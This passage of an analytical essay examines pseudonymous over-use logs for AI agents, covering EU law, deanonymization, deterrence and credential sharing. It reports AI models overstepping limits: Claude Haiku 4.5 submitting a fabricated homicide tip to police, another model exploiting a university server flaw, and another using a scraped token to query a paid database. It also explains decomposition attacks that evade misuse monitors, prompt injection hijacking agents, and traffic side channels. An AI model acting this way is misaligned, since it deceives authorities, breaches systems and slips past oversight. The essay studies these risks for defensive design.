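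None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

Pseudonymous entries could probably meet the Act's logging requirements, because Article 12 does not generally require logs to name an agent's principal or user. It requires names only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the results.

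However, unlinkable entries would be a poor substitute for these logs, because an investigator trying to find out when a system began to malfunction needs to know which entries came from that system and in what order. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

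A company could therefore keep a detailed log of each high-risk system, with pseudonyms instead of customers' names, and also send entries to a separate over-use log. Regulators could still ask for the detailed log. When the same company develops both an AI system and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office will generally be able to inspect the company's records and order it to preserve data. Alice's anonymity would also depend on whether the company's records link her pseudonym to her name.

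## What would such a log miss, and what would it still reveal?

An over-use log identifies a principal only when two entries share a serial number. Harmful actions that aren't repeated leave entries that look like everyone else's. Although the cryptography hides the principal's name, the wording or timing of an entry may still reveal who the principal is.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several times when Claude, the company's AI model, acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in a police tip form.

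According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had discovered it only on 28 September. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the department's objection to an AI system "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person".

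Suppose the site had required a token for each tip from an agent, with a limit of one tip per case per month. Anthropic would have been the principal, because it ran the test. The agent would have used a valid token, and the log would have gained one entry with the class "homicide tip", the month, a serial number, an exposure tag and a proof. An honest witness's agent would have produced an entry of the same form. Nothing in the test agent's entry would have shown that the tip was false or that it came from Anthropic.

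If the site reserved these tokens for agents, the token would have addressed one part of the police's complaint, because the department could have seen from the start that software had filled in the form. The log would also have identified Anthropic if another test run had sent a tip about the same case that month, but it would equally have identified the principal behind two truthful tips.

Some of the other actions would probably not have created a log entry at all. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, then found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. A log gains an entry only when a website asks the agent for a token,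 and an agent that gets in through a flaw skips that step. The 1988 scheme has the same limit, since it exposes a customer who spends a coin twice but not one who leaves without paying.

Anthropic found most of these cases by searching transcripts, the full records of its models' sessions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much effort such a search can take. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three, but the search missed some sessions that had internet access, and a fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others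 as serious.

Both stages depended on what the transcripts contained, so this kind of search would not work on a log containing only serial numbers, tags and proofs.

However, a search of private transcripts leaves outsiders dependent on the company that holds them. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the October report does not give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, said the disclosure showed the need for independent verification. An outside log could meet that need only if it held enough detail for outsiders to recognise a harmful action.

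For a single harmful action, checking beforehand is more useful than any log. Anthropic has built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it described. It has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### A harmful project in harmless pieces

A person can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, which researchers call a decomposition attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from direct harm, where a single message is enough to carry out the harmful intent. An attacker can spread the requests over time and across different tools and agents. In one of the benchmark's test sets, every second request is harmless and unrelated to the project.

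In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets around the world. A separate program broke the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues recount in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026).

Brown and colleagues tested how well a monitor that reads only one session at a time detects attacks split up in this way. Their simulated attacker was a weak model that directed stronger ones through difficult cybersecurity exercises. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37–40% with help from the stronger models, which were not told the overall aim. At modest false-alarm rates, the monitor caught nearly every attack when all the pieces appeared in one session, but only 20% when the attacker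 spread them over several accounts.

They then built a monitor that compares sessions across accounts. It scores each request for suspicion and groups requests with similar content. Once a group accumulates enough evidence, a language model reviews the group. In simulated traffic, this monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew.

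This monitor groups requests by content, so it might also work on anonymous log entries if an auditor could read their text. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematical limits on monitoring by content alone. It considers an ideal monitor that can identify exactly what help each request provides, but not which answers the same person will later combine.

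Suppose that an attacker needs three pieces of help from an AI service. Honest users want the same pieces for their own reasons, and the least popular piece has ten honest requests. The monitor cannot tell the attacker's request from those ten. To be sure of stopping the attack, it has to refuse all eleven. If it does this only half the time, it refuses five honest requests on average, and the attack succeeds half the time. In general, if the monitor refuses an average of B honest requests, the attacker's chance of success is at least

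1 − B/D,

where D is the number of honest requests for the least popular piece. If the monitor has to guard against several harmful projects, D is the sum of these numbers.

Sun and colleagues applied this result to 91 programming tasks that AI services refuse when asked directly. They collected 11,393 honest requests for the functions that the tasks require. D came to 1,998, so to stop every task, even the ideal monitor would have to refuse about 17.5% of the honest requests.

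In that calculation, the attacker tries each piece only once. If a request has an even chance of getting through, at least one of five independent tries will succeed 97% of the time. The attacker can also learn from each refusal. In one test, an attacker who adapted in this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who did not.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies for deciding which requests to refuse, one of which used an exact list of the functions each request provides. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the policies, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on their first attempt and every time by their second.

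A monitor does much better if honest users keep recognisable accounts and the attacker does not adapt. Most honest requests then come from familiar identities while the attacker uses fresh ones, so the monitor can treat newcomers as more suspect. An over-use log would remove this clue, because every permitted entry would appear to come from a newcomer, whether or not its principal was honest.

The log would also make new identities harder to get, as Sun and colleagues recommend. If each principal can get only one credential, a project that needs 40 actions of one class takes at least four days under a limit of ten a day. But the attacker may be willing to wait, or may recruit three accomplices and finish in a day. A project's actions may also fall into different classes, each with its own limit.

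The log's designer also could not define a class for every harmful project because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out, the full set of harmful intents is "unknowable in advance".

### The crowd behind an entry

An honest principal may be less anonymous than the cryptography alone would imply. Their anonymity set is everyone who could have produced the entry, given what an observer knows. The zero-knowledge proof hides the principal among everyone with a valid credential, but other clues make the set smaller. If 10,000 people hold credentials for posting reviews and one of them reviews a kettle, the choice of product is a clue to who wrote the review.

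| What the shop knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| The reviewer has a valid credential | 10,000 |
| The reviewer bought this kettle | 200 |
| The kettle arrived in the past week | 12 |
| The review mentions a caravan, and one of those customers also bought a caravan heater | 1 |

The shop can make a good guess at who wrote the review without breaking any cryptography. The set can also give less protection than its size suggests. If one of the 200 kettle buyers writes most of the shop's reviews, she is the most likely author even before the shop considers the delivery date.

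Unlinkable entries limit how far the shop can narrow down who wrote a review. Suppose 200 credential holders bought a kettle, 150 bought a toaster, and only three bought both. If a kettle review and a toaster review carried the same pseudonym, the shop would know that one of those three had written both. Without a shared pseudonym, the kettle reviewer could be any of 200 people and the toaster reviewer any of 150.

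Network addresses are another clue. If Alice's agent runs on her own computer, it contacts the shop from her home connection, and one visit is enough to link the review to her household. An agent on a shared platform reveals less, because many other people's agents use the same addresses.

### Clues in the words and the timing

Language models have made it much easier to identify people from what they write. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an automated method on pairs of online profiles, where they knew each pair belonged to one person. In one experiment, they removed identifying links from accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site, and tried to match the accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Language models extracted personal details from the text, a search found profiles with similar details, and a model compared the best candidates.

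In the most successful experiment, the method found the right match for 68% of users, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost no correct matches at that accuracy.

Log entries would probably be harder to match than these profiles. A profile may contain years of comments, whereas a log entry contains one piece of text that nobody can link to the principal's other entries. An agent may also write in its own style instead of its principal's. But it will often repeat facts the principal supplied, such as the caravan, and this method relies on facts.

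Timing can reveal information about a prompt even to an observer who cannot read it. To save computation, an AI company may store the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share these stored results, one of them can submit a guess and learn from the delay whether somebody else recently sent the same text.

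In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues detected this kind of sharing between customers at seven companies, including OpenAI. An outsider has to guess the prompt starting with its first word, so the method is better for confirming a suspected request than for discovering an unknown one.

Someone who can watch Alice's internet connection can learn more. Many AI services send a reply while the model is still writing it, a few word fragments at a time. Encryption hides the words, but not the size of each data packet or the time between packets. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained programs to recognise the topic of a conversation from these patterns, and tested them on 28 models. In a scenario where only one conversation in 10,000 was about a sensitive topic, the programs could find 5–20% of the sensitive conversations for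 many of the models, with no false alarms.

An internet provider could combine this technique with the log. If Alice's connection showed a conversation about an unsolved murder at 11:25 p.m., and the log recorded a homicide tip at 11:27, the provider would have good reason to connect the two.

McDonald and Bar Or tried several remedies, including adding random padding to the packets and sending word fragments in batches. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

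### What concealment costs an auditor

The log's designer can also protect principals by recording less. The police tip shows how this would affect an audit. The strongest sign that the tip was false was in its wording. It referred to a description of the culprit, but Anthropic noted in its report that the website did not give one. The table compares four versions of the log.

| What the log shows | What an observer could use to identify the principal | What an auditor could notice |
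|---|---|---|
| The full text and exact time | Personal details in the text, and a time to compare with network records | The tip refers to a description that does not exist |
| "Homicide tip" and the exact time | A time to compare with network records | A sudden burst of tips |
| "Homicide tip" and the month | The principal's interest in an unsolved murder | An unusually high number of tips that month |
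| "Form submission" and the month | Very little | An unusually high number of forms of all kinds |

If the principal's software also used the coarse class to calculate the serial number, the log could expose an honest principal for one restaurant booking and one police tip. The website could avoid this by using the precise class for the serial number and reporting only the coarse one to the log. But outsiders need the precise class to check the proof, unless the proof hides the precise class too.

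Releasing entries in batches makes their timing less informative. If agents send three bulk mailings each hour, an observer who knows the hour of one mailing has three candidates, but a daily batch contains 72. The delay also gives a misbehaving agent more time. At Cloudflare's illustrative rate of five requests per second, an agent could make 432,000 requests before the log's keeper compared the day's entries. Batching also hides the order of events, which an investigator may need to work out what caused what.

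Encryption keeps an action's text available without letting everyone read it. The software has to pad the encrypted text to a standard size, or an observer could easily tell a 50-word tip from a 5,000-word report by its length. Deciding who should have the key is more difficult. If only Alice has it, an auditor cannot search the log for false tips the way Anthropic searched its transcripts. The auditor also cannot ask principals to open a random sample of entries, as the bank does with candidate coins, because nobody knows whom to ask. If a trustee has the key, the search becomes possible, but the trustee can also read every caravan owner's review.

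A zero-knowledge proof could reveal one chosen fact about the hidden text, such as that a mailing went to fewer than 1,000 addresses, without revealing the addresses or the message. But someone would have to choose that fact in advance, and a proof about the number of recipients would not show whether the message was a fraud.

Payments involve the same trade-off. *MinMandate* (2026) proposes payment authorisation that hides the agent's task. Suppose Alice tells her agent to buy a particular medicine for no more than $50. A payment company that received her full instruction could infer what illness she has. If it received only her approval and the limit, it could still refuse a charge of $60, but it could not tell that the agent had bought the wrong medicine for $40, because it would have no instruction to compare with the purchase.

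As a compromise, each website could keep the text and the shared log could hold only the token. The Philadelphia police found the false tip in their site's records after Anthropic told them about it. An investigator who suspected a particular log entry could likewise ask the website's operator what the agent had done. But someone would first have to suspect that entry, and if an attacker had divided a project among twenty websites, each would hold one harmless-looking piece.

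## Would being identified afterwards deter misuse by agents?

The log's keeper can identify Alice only after her agent has sent the extra mailings. The log can therefore reduce misuse only if people expect to lose more from over-use than they gain.

### When over-use stops paying

Suppose that a principal makes m uses beyond the limit before anyone compares the records, and that each is worth G to her. She gains mG whether or not anyone catches her. With probability p, someone identifies her and makes her pay a penalty P. Her expected profit is mG − pP, so if she cares only about money, over-use stops paying when

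pP > mG.

Economists often reason about deterrence in this way, but no published work appears to apply the condition to a log of agents' actions.

The size of m depends partly on how many verifiers accept the same token. Each verifier can refuse a serial number it has already seen, so a token works once at each. With n tokens and v verifiers, a cheat gets n × v uses instead of n, or n × (v − 1) extra. A person who takes one token to four shops gets three extra uses, while software that takes five tokens to 2,001 websites gets 10,000.

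Suppose each extra use is worth $1 and p is 80%. The person gains $3, so any penalty above $3.75 is enough. The software earns its owner $10,000, so the penalty must exceed $12,500. A fixed fine of $100 would deter the person but leave the software's owner with an expected profit of $9,920.

### The delay before comparison

At Cloudflare's example rate of five requests per second, software makes 10,000 extra uses in about 33 minutes. If it has enough tokens and websites to continue at that rate, the penalty needed to deter misuse grows in proportion to the delay before identification.

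| Time before the keeper compares records | Extra uses | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 | $6.25 |
| 1 minute | 300 | $375 |
| 33 minutes | 10,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 day | 432,000 | $540,000 |

The chance that the cryptography fails to expose a cheat matters far less than the delay before records are compared. For a 1988 coin made from 40 candidates, that chance is about one in a million, which adds one cent to the $12,500 penalty needed for deterrence. With 20 candidates, it is 1 in 1,024 and adds about $12. Even these figures overstate the effect for software that reuses tokens thousands of times, because it would have to escape exposure every time. Comparing records after one minute instead of 33 lowers the necessary penalty by more than $12,000.

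A long delay also makes the penalty harder to collect. In the opinion on the digital euro, Jager warns that a delay gives an attacker more time to profit and to move to another jurisdiction. An attacker may cut devices off from the network to prolong the delay. If the chance of collecting a penalty fell from 80% to 40% over a day, the last figure in the table would double to $1,080,000.

Websites could shorten the delay by immediately reporting a random sample of uses, such as one in 100. Software that keeps reusing one token would then make about 200 uses, on average, before the keeper receives two reports with the same serial number. That takes 40 seconds at five uses per second. If the keeper then tells every site to refuse the token, a penalty of about $250 is enough.

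### Preventing over-use instead

Jager traces the choice between preventing double-spending and detecting it later to the CAP theorem. Under this theorem, if two computers in a system lose their connection, they cannot both keep answering requests and guarantee that their answers agree. Similarly, two shops that lose contact with the bank must either stop accepting coins or risk accepting the same one.

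Jager also considers a "semi-offline" arrangement, where the payer is offline but the shop is online and can check each coin before accepting it. Websites are usually online too, so they could make a similar check before acting. For example, a mailing service could send a serial number to a shared record and wait for a reply before sending 50,000 emails. The record would not need to contain the emails.

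The disadvantage is that the mailing service would have to stop when it could not reach the record. Jager suggests that a digital euro could use online checks by default and secure hardware as a fallback. A log of agents' actions could likewise rely on exposing misuse afterwards only when the shared record was unavailable, or when an action was too minor to delay.

Secure hardware could prevent some over-use during such an outage. If a chip holds Alice's tokens and deletes each one after use, copying her agent does not copy the tokens, and all the copies must get their tokens from the same chip. But Jager cautions that hardware that can securely store a secret key may not be able to enforce single use, because complex rules are harder to protect from tampering. Checkm8, a flaw in the start-up code of Apple devices, could not be patched and had the potential to compromise millions of phones.

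Guiraud and colleagues add that a chip protects the contents of one wallet but cannot keep a shared record consistent. The chip also makes everyone dependent on its manufacturer.

Even an imperfect chip makes cheating more expensive, which helps when auditors check only some payments. In *On the continuum between on-line and off-line E-cash systems — I*, Yacobi (1997) considered a cheat who spends C on tampering with a wallet and then makes payments worth one unit each. If auditors check one payment in d at random, her chance of recovering her costs undetected is roughly e^(−C/d). Suppose auditors check one payment in 100 and each payment is worth $1. If tampering costs $500, she needs 500 payments to break even, and the chance that auditors check none of them is about 0.7%. If she can copy a token in software for $5, she needs only five, and the chance is 95%.

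Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues combine prevention with detection in *Secure and Privacy-preserving CBDC Offline Payments using a Secure Element*. A phone does most of the calculation, while a secure chip deletes spent tokens and signs each payment. In their tests, a smart card authorised a payment in under 0.4 seconds. If someone defeats the chip and double-spends, an auditor can decrypt their identity.

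They include the chip because penalties may not deter a government or a well-funded group that wants to damage trust in a currency. The same objection applies to agents. Someone who uses them to spread false rumours before an election may not care about losing money, in which case no realistic fine would satisfy the condition above.

### Who should pay?

An agent has no money of its own to lose, so a penalty has to influence the people who choose, build or supervise it.

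The principal is the obvious person to penalise, because the exposure tag identifies her. But a court cannot collect more than she has. If Alice has $2,000 and p is 80%, the threat of losing it all deters her only from schemes involving fewer than 1,600 extra uses worth a dollar each. Software can exceed that number in under six minutes. A penalty also cannot deter accidental reuse, though it may persuade her to buy more reliable software.

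The company that deploys the agent is often better able to prevent accidents, because it can keep one counter for all of a customer's copies of the agent and test what happens when a connection fails. It probably also has more money. But if it must pay for its customers' deliberate abuse, it may demand their names and monitor everything they do, which would defeat the purpose of an anonymous log. And if Alice runs an agent on her own computer, there may be no such company.

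A stake solves the collection problem, because the issuer already holds the money and does not need to find its owner. Crapis and Buterin's payment system for AI models uses one stake for reused tickets and another for policy violations. But the stake must exceed what a user can gain from over-use before it is detected. Even if the issuer is certain to collect, that means more than $10,000 for the 33-minute delay and more than $432,000 for a one-day delay, and few people would lock up that much to send a newsletter.

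A deploying company could instead deposit one stake for all its customers. For a company with a million customers, a $432,000 stake comes to about 43 cents per customer. The company would then have a reason to stop over-use early, but if many customers cheated on the same day, their combined gains could far exceed the stake.

A penalty large enough to deter Alice may still not compensate her victims. A $100 stake divided among 2,000 websites pays each five cents. Androulaki and colleagues note that shops have reason to refuse offline payments if double-spending may leave them unpaid. Websites might likewise refuse anonymous agents if the issuer keeps the fine and the websites bear the damage.

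### When someone else controls the agent

The condition above assumes that the person who gains from over-use also bears the penalty. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and Alice's agent follows them, which is called prompt injection. The attacker benefits from every extra mailing, but the log exposes Alice, so the attacker avoids the penalty however large it is. The same is true if a thief copies Alice's secret key.

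The protections against framing do not help Alice, because the attacker has used her real key. She can say that someone hijacked her agent, but a guilty principal can say the same.

An attacker might also cause over-use to learn who Alice is. A website that wanted to identify an anonymous reviewer could trick her agent into using one token for two different reviews. The site would then have apparently valid evidence to send to the organisation that knows her name.

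High penalties make these attacks worse. Suppose attackers hijack the agents of one in 1,000 honest principals each year. If each victim has to pay $12,500, the average cost to an honest principal is $12.50 a year. If slow comparison raises the penalty to $540,000, the average cost rises to $540 a year, all of it paid by the few whose agents were hijacked.

A better defence is to prevent the agent from using tokens on its own. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) describes schemes that divide a credential among several devices, so that using it requires a certain number of them. These schemes are meant to protect users who lose a device, but they could also protect Alice from a hijacked agent. The agent could hold one part and her phone another, and the phone would check that each token was new before helping to use it. This check needs no human judgement, so Alice would not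 have to approve every action. It would stop over-use, but a hijacker could still use her permitted mailings for fraud.

Alice also needs a way to cancel a stolen credential. Slamanig explains that this is difficult in anonymous systems, because websites cannot look up a fixed serial number on a list of cancelled credentials. Such a number would link all her actions. Websites can check whether a credential has been cancelled without learning which one it is, but that requires extra computation. An issuer could instead replace credentials frequently and let the old ones expire. But if Alice collects a new credential just before using it, the timing may reveal who she is.

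The law would still have to decide who pays for over-use that happens before Alice reports the theft. If reporting a theft cancelled the penalty, a cheat could make 10,000 extra uses and then claim that someone had stolen her key. The law could compromise by capping what Alice owes for uses before the report and charging her nothing for later ones. The cap would also limit the penalty for a cheat who lied, so the compromise would work only if the keeper compared records quickly.

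### Lending and selling a credential

If each person may send five mailings a day, a spammer can send 10,000 without exceeding any limit by renting the unused allowances of 2,000 people. No serial number repeats, so the log doesn't reveal anyone's identity.

The risk of exposure discourages people from handing over a whole credential. If Alice rents hers to a spammer for $5 and the spammer exceeds the limit, Alice can be identified from the log. If the penalty is $12,500, she loses money on average when her chance of having to pay it is more than 1 in 2,500.

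But Alice can keep the credential and charge the spammer a fee for answering challenges. When a website sends the spammer a challenge, the spammer forwards it to Alice's software, which returns a valid response and counts the uses. Alice doesn't have to trust the spammer to respect the limit.

Slamanig sees no complete solution to the sharing of anonymous credentials. Issuers can tie a credential to a secure chip, but its owner can lend the whole device to a friend. Other proposals add a photograph of the owner or a biometric measurement such as a fingerprint. These work better in person than online, and they suit agents badly. Alice would lose much of the benefit of using an agent if she had to show her face each time it acted.

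### Tokens tied to a valuable secret

Another approach is to make a token useless without a secret that its owner would not want to share. Durak, Marco and colleagues (2024) define and test several versions of this in *Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding*. According to C4DT's project summary, *non/transferable anonymous tokens*, a client cannot sell a token without giving the buyer a valuable secret.

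For example, suppose the secret gives access to an account containing $500. If Alice sells a token for $2, the buyer needs the secret to use it and could empty the account. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of this, her expected loss is $50. This doesn't affect her anonymity, because the website never receives the secret. Slamanig considers the general approach hard to put into practice, presumably in part because everyone, including people with little money, would need a secret valuable enough to protect.

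Kretzler and Li (2025) found in *No Honor Among Crooks* that the design fails if the seller helps the buyer use the token. As in the spammer example, Alice can do the part that requires the secret herself, so the buyer gets access without learning the secret.

Their solution, which they call betrayability, makes such help as dangerous as handing over the secret. Whenever a buyer can use a purchased token with the seller's help, the buyer can also steal the seller's secret undetected during the exchange. Alice therefore has to trust the buyer with her $500 whether she helps or hands over the secret. Kretzler and Li prove that their protocol has this property and have built a working version.

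This creates a problem for people who use agents legitimately. Whether Alice gives a token to her agent or sells it, the software that uses it may run on another company's servers, and the website sees the same messages. The cases differ in whose purposes the software serves, which the cryptography cannot check.

With tokens like those Durak and colleagues propose, Alice would have to entrust her valuable secret to the agent, where a hijacker or a dishonest employee of the company could take it. If she instead kept the secret on her phone and let the phone help the agent, as in the defence against hijacking described above, betrayability would make that help unsafe. The agent would be in the buyer's position, and whoever controlled it could steal her secret without her knowledge.

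Some other designs prevent transfer in different ways. *T3AT* (2026) criticises existing designs for often relying on trusted hardware or a central party. It divides the power to issue and accept tokens among several organisations, which reduces the harm one dishonest organisation can do but does not let a website check whether the software presenting a token works for the person who obtained it.

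Issuers could instead allow delegation openly. Slamanig describes credentials that a user can pass on to another person or device without revealing who passed them on. Alice might give her agent a credential for one mailing a day and keep the other four for herself, which would limit what someone who hijacked the agent could do. But she could also give the same limited credential to a stranger who paid her, and the log entries would look the same in both cases.

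Even a non-transferable token would not stop Alice from selling her agent's services. A stranger could pay her $2 to have the agent post a favourable review. The agent would use her own token, within her limit, and her secret would never leave her phone.
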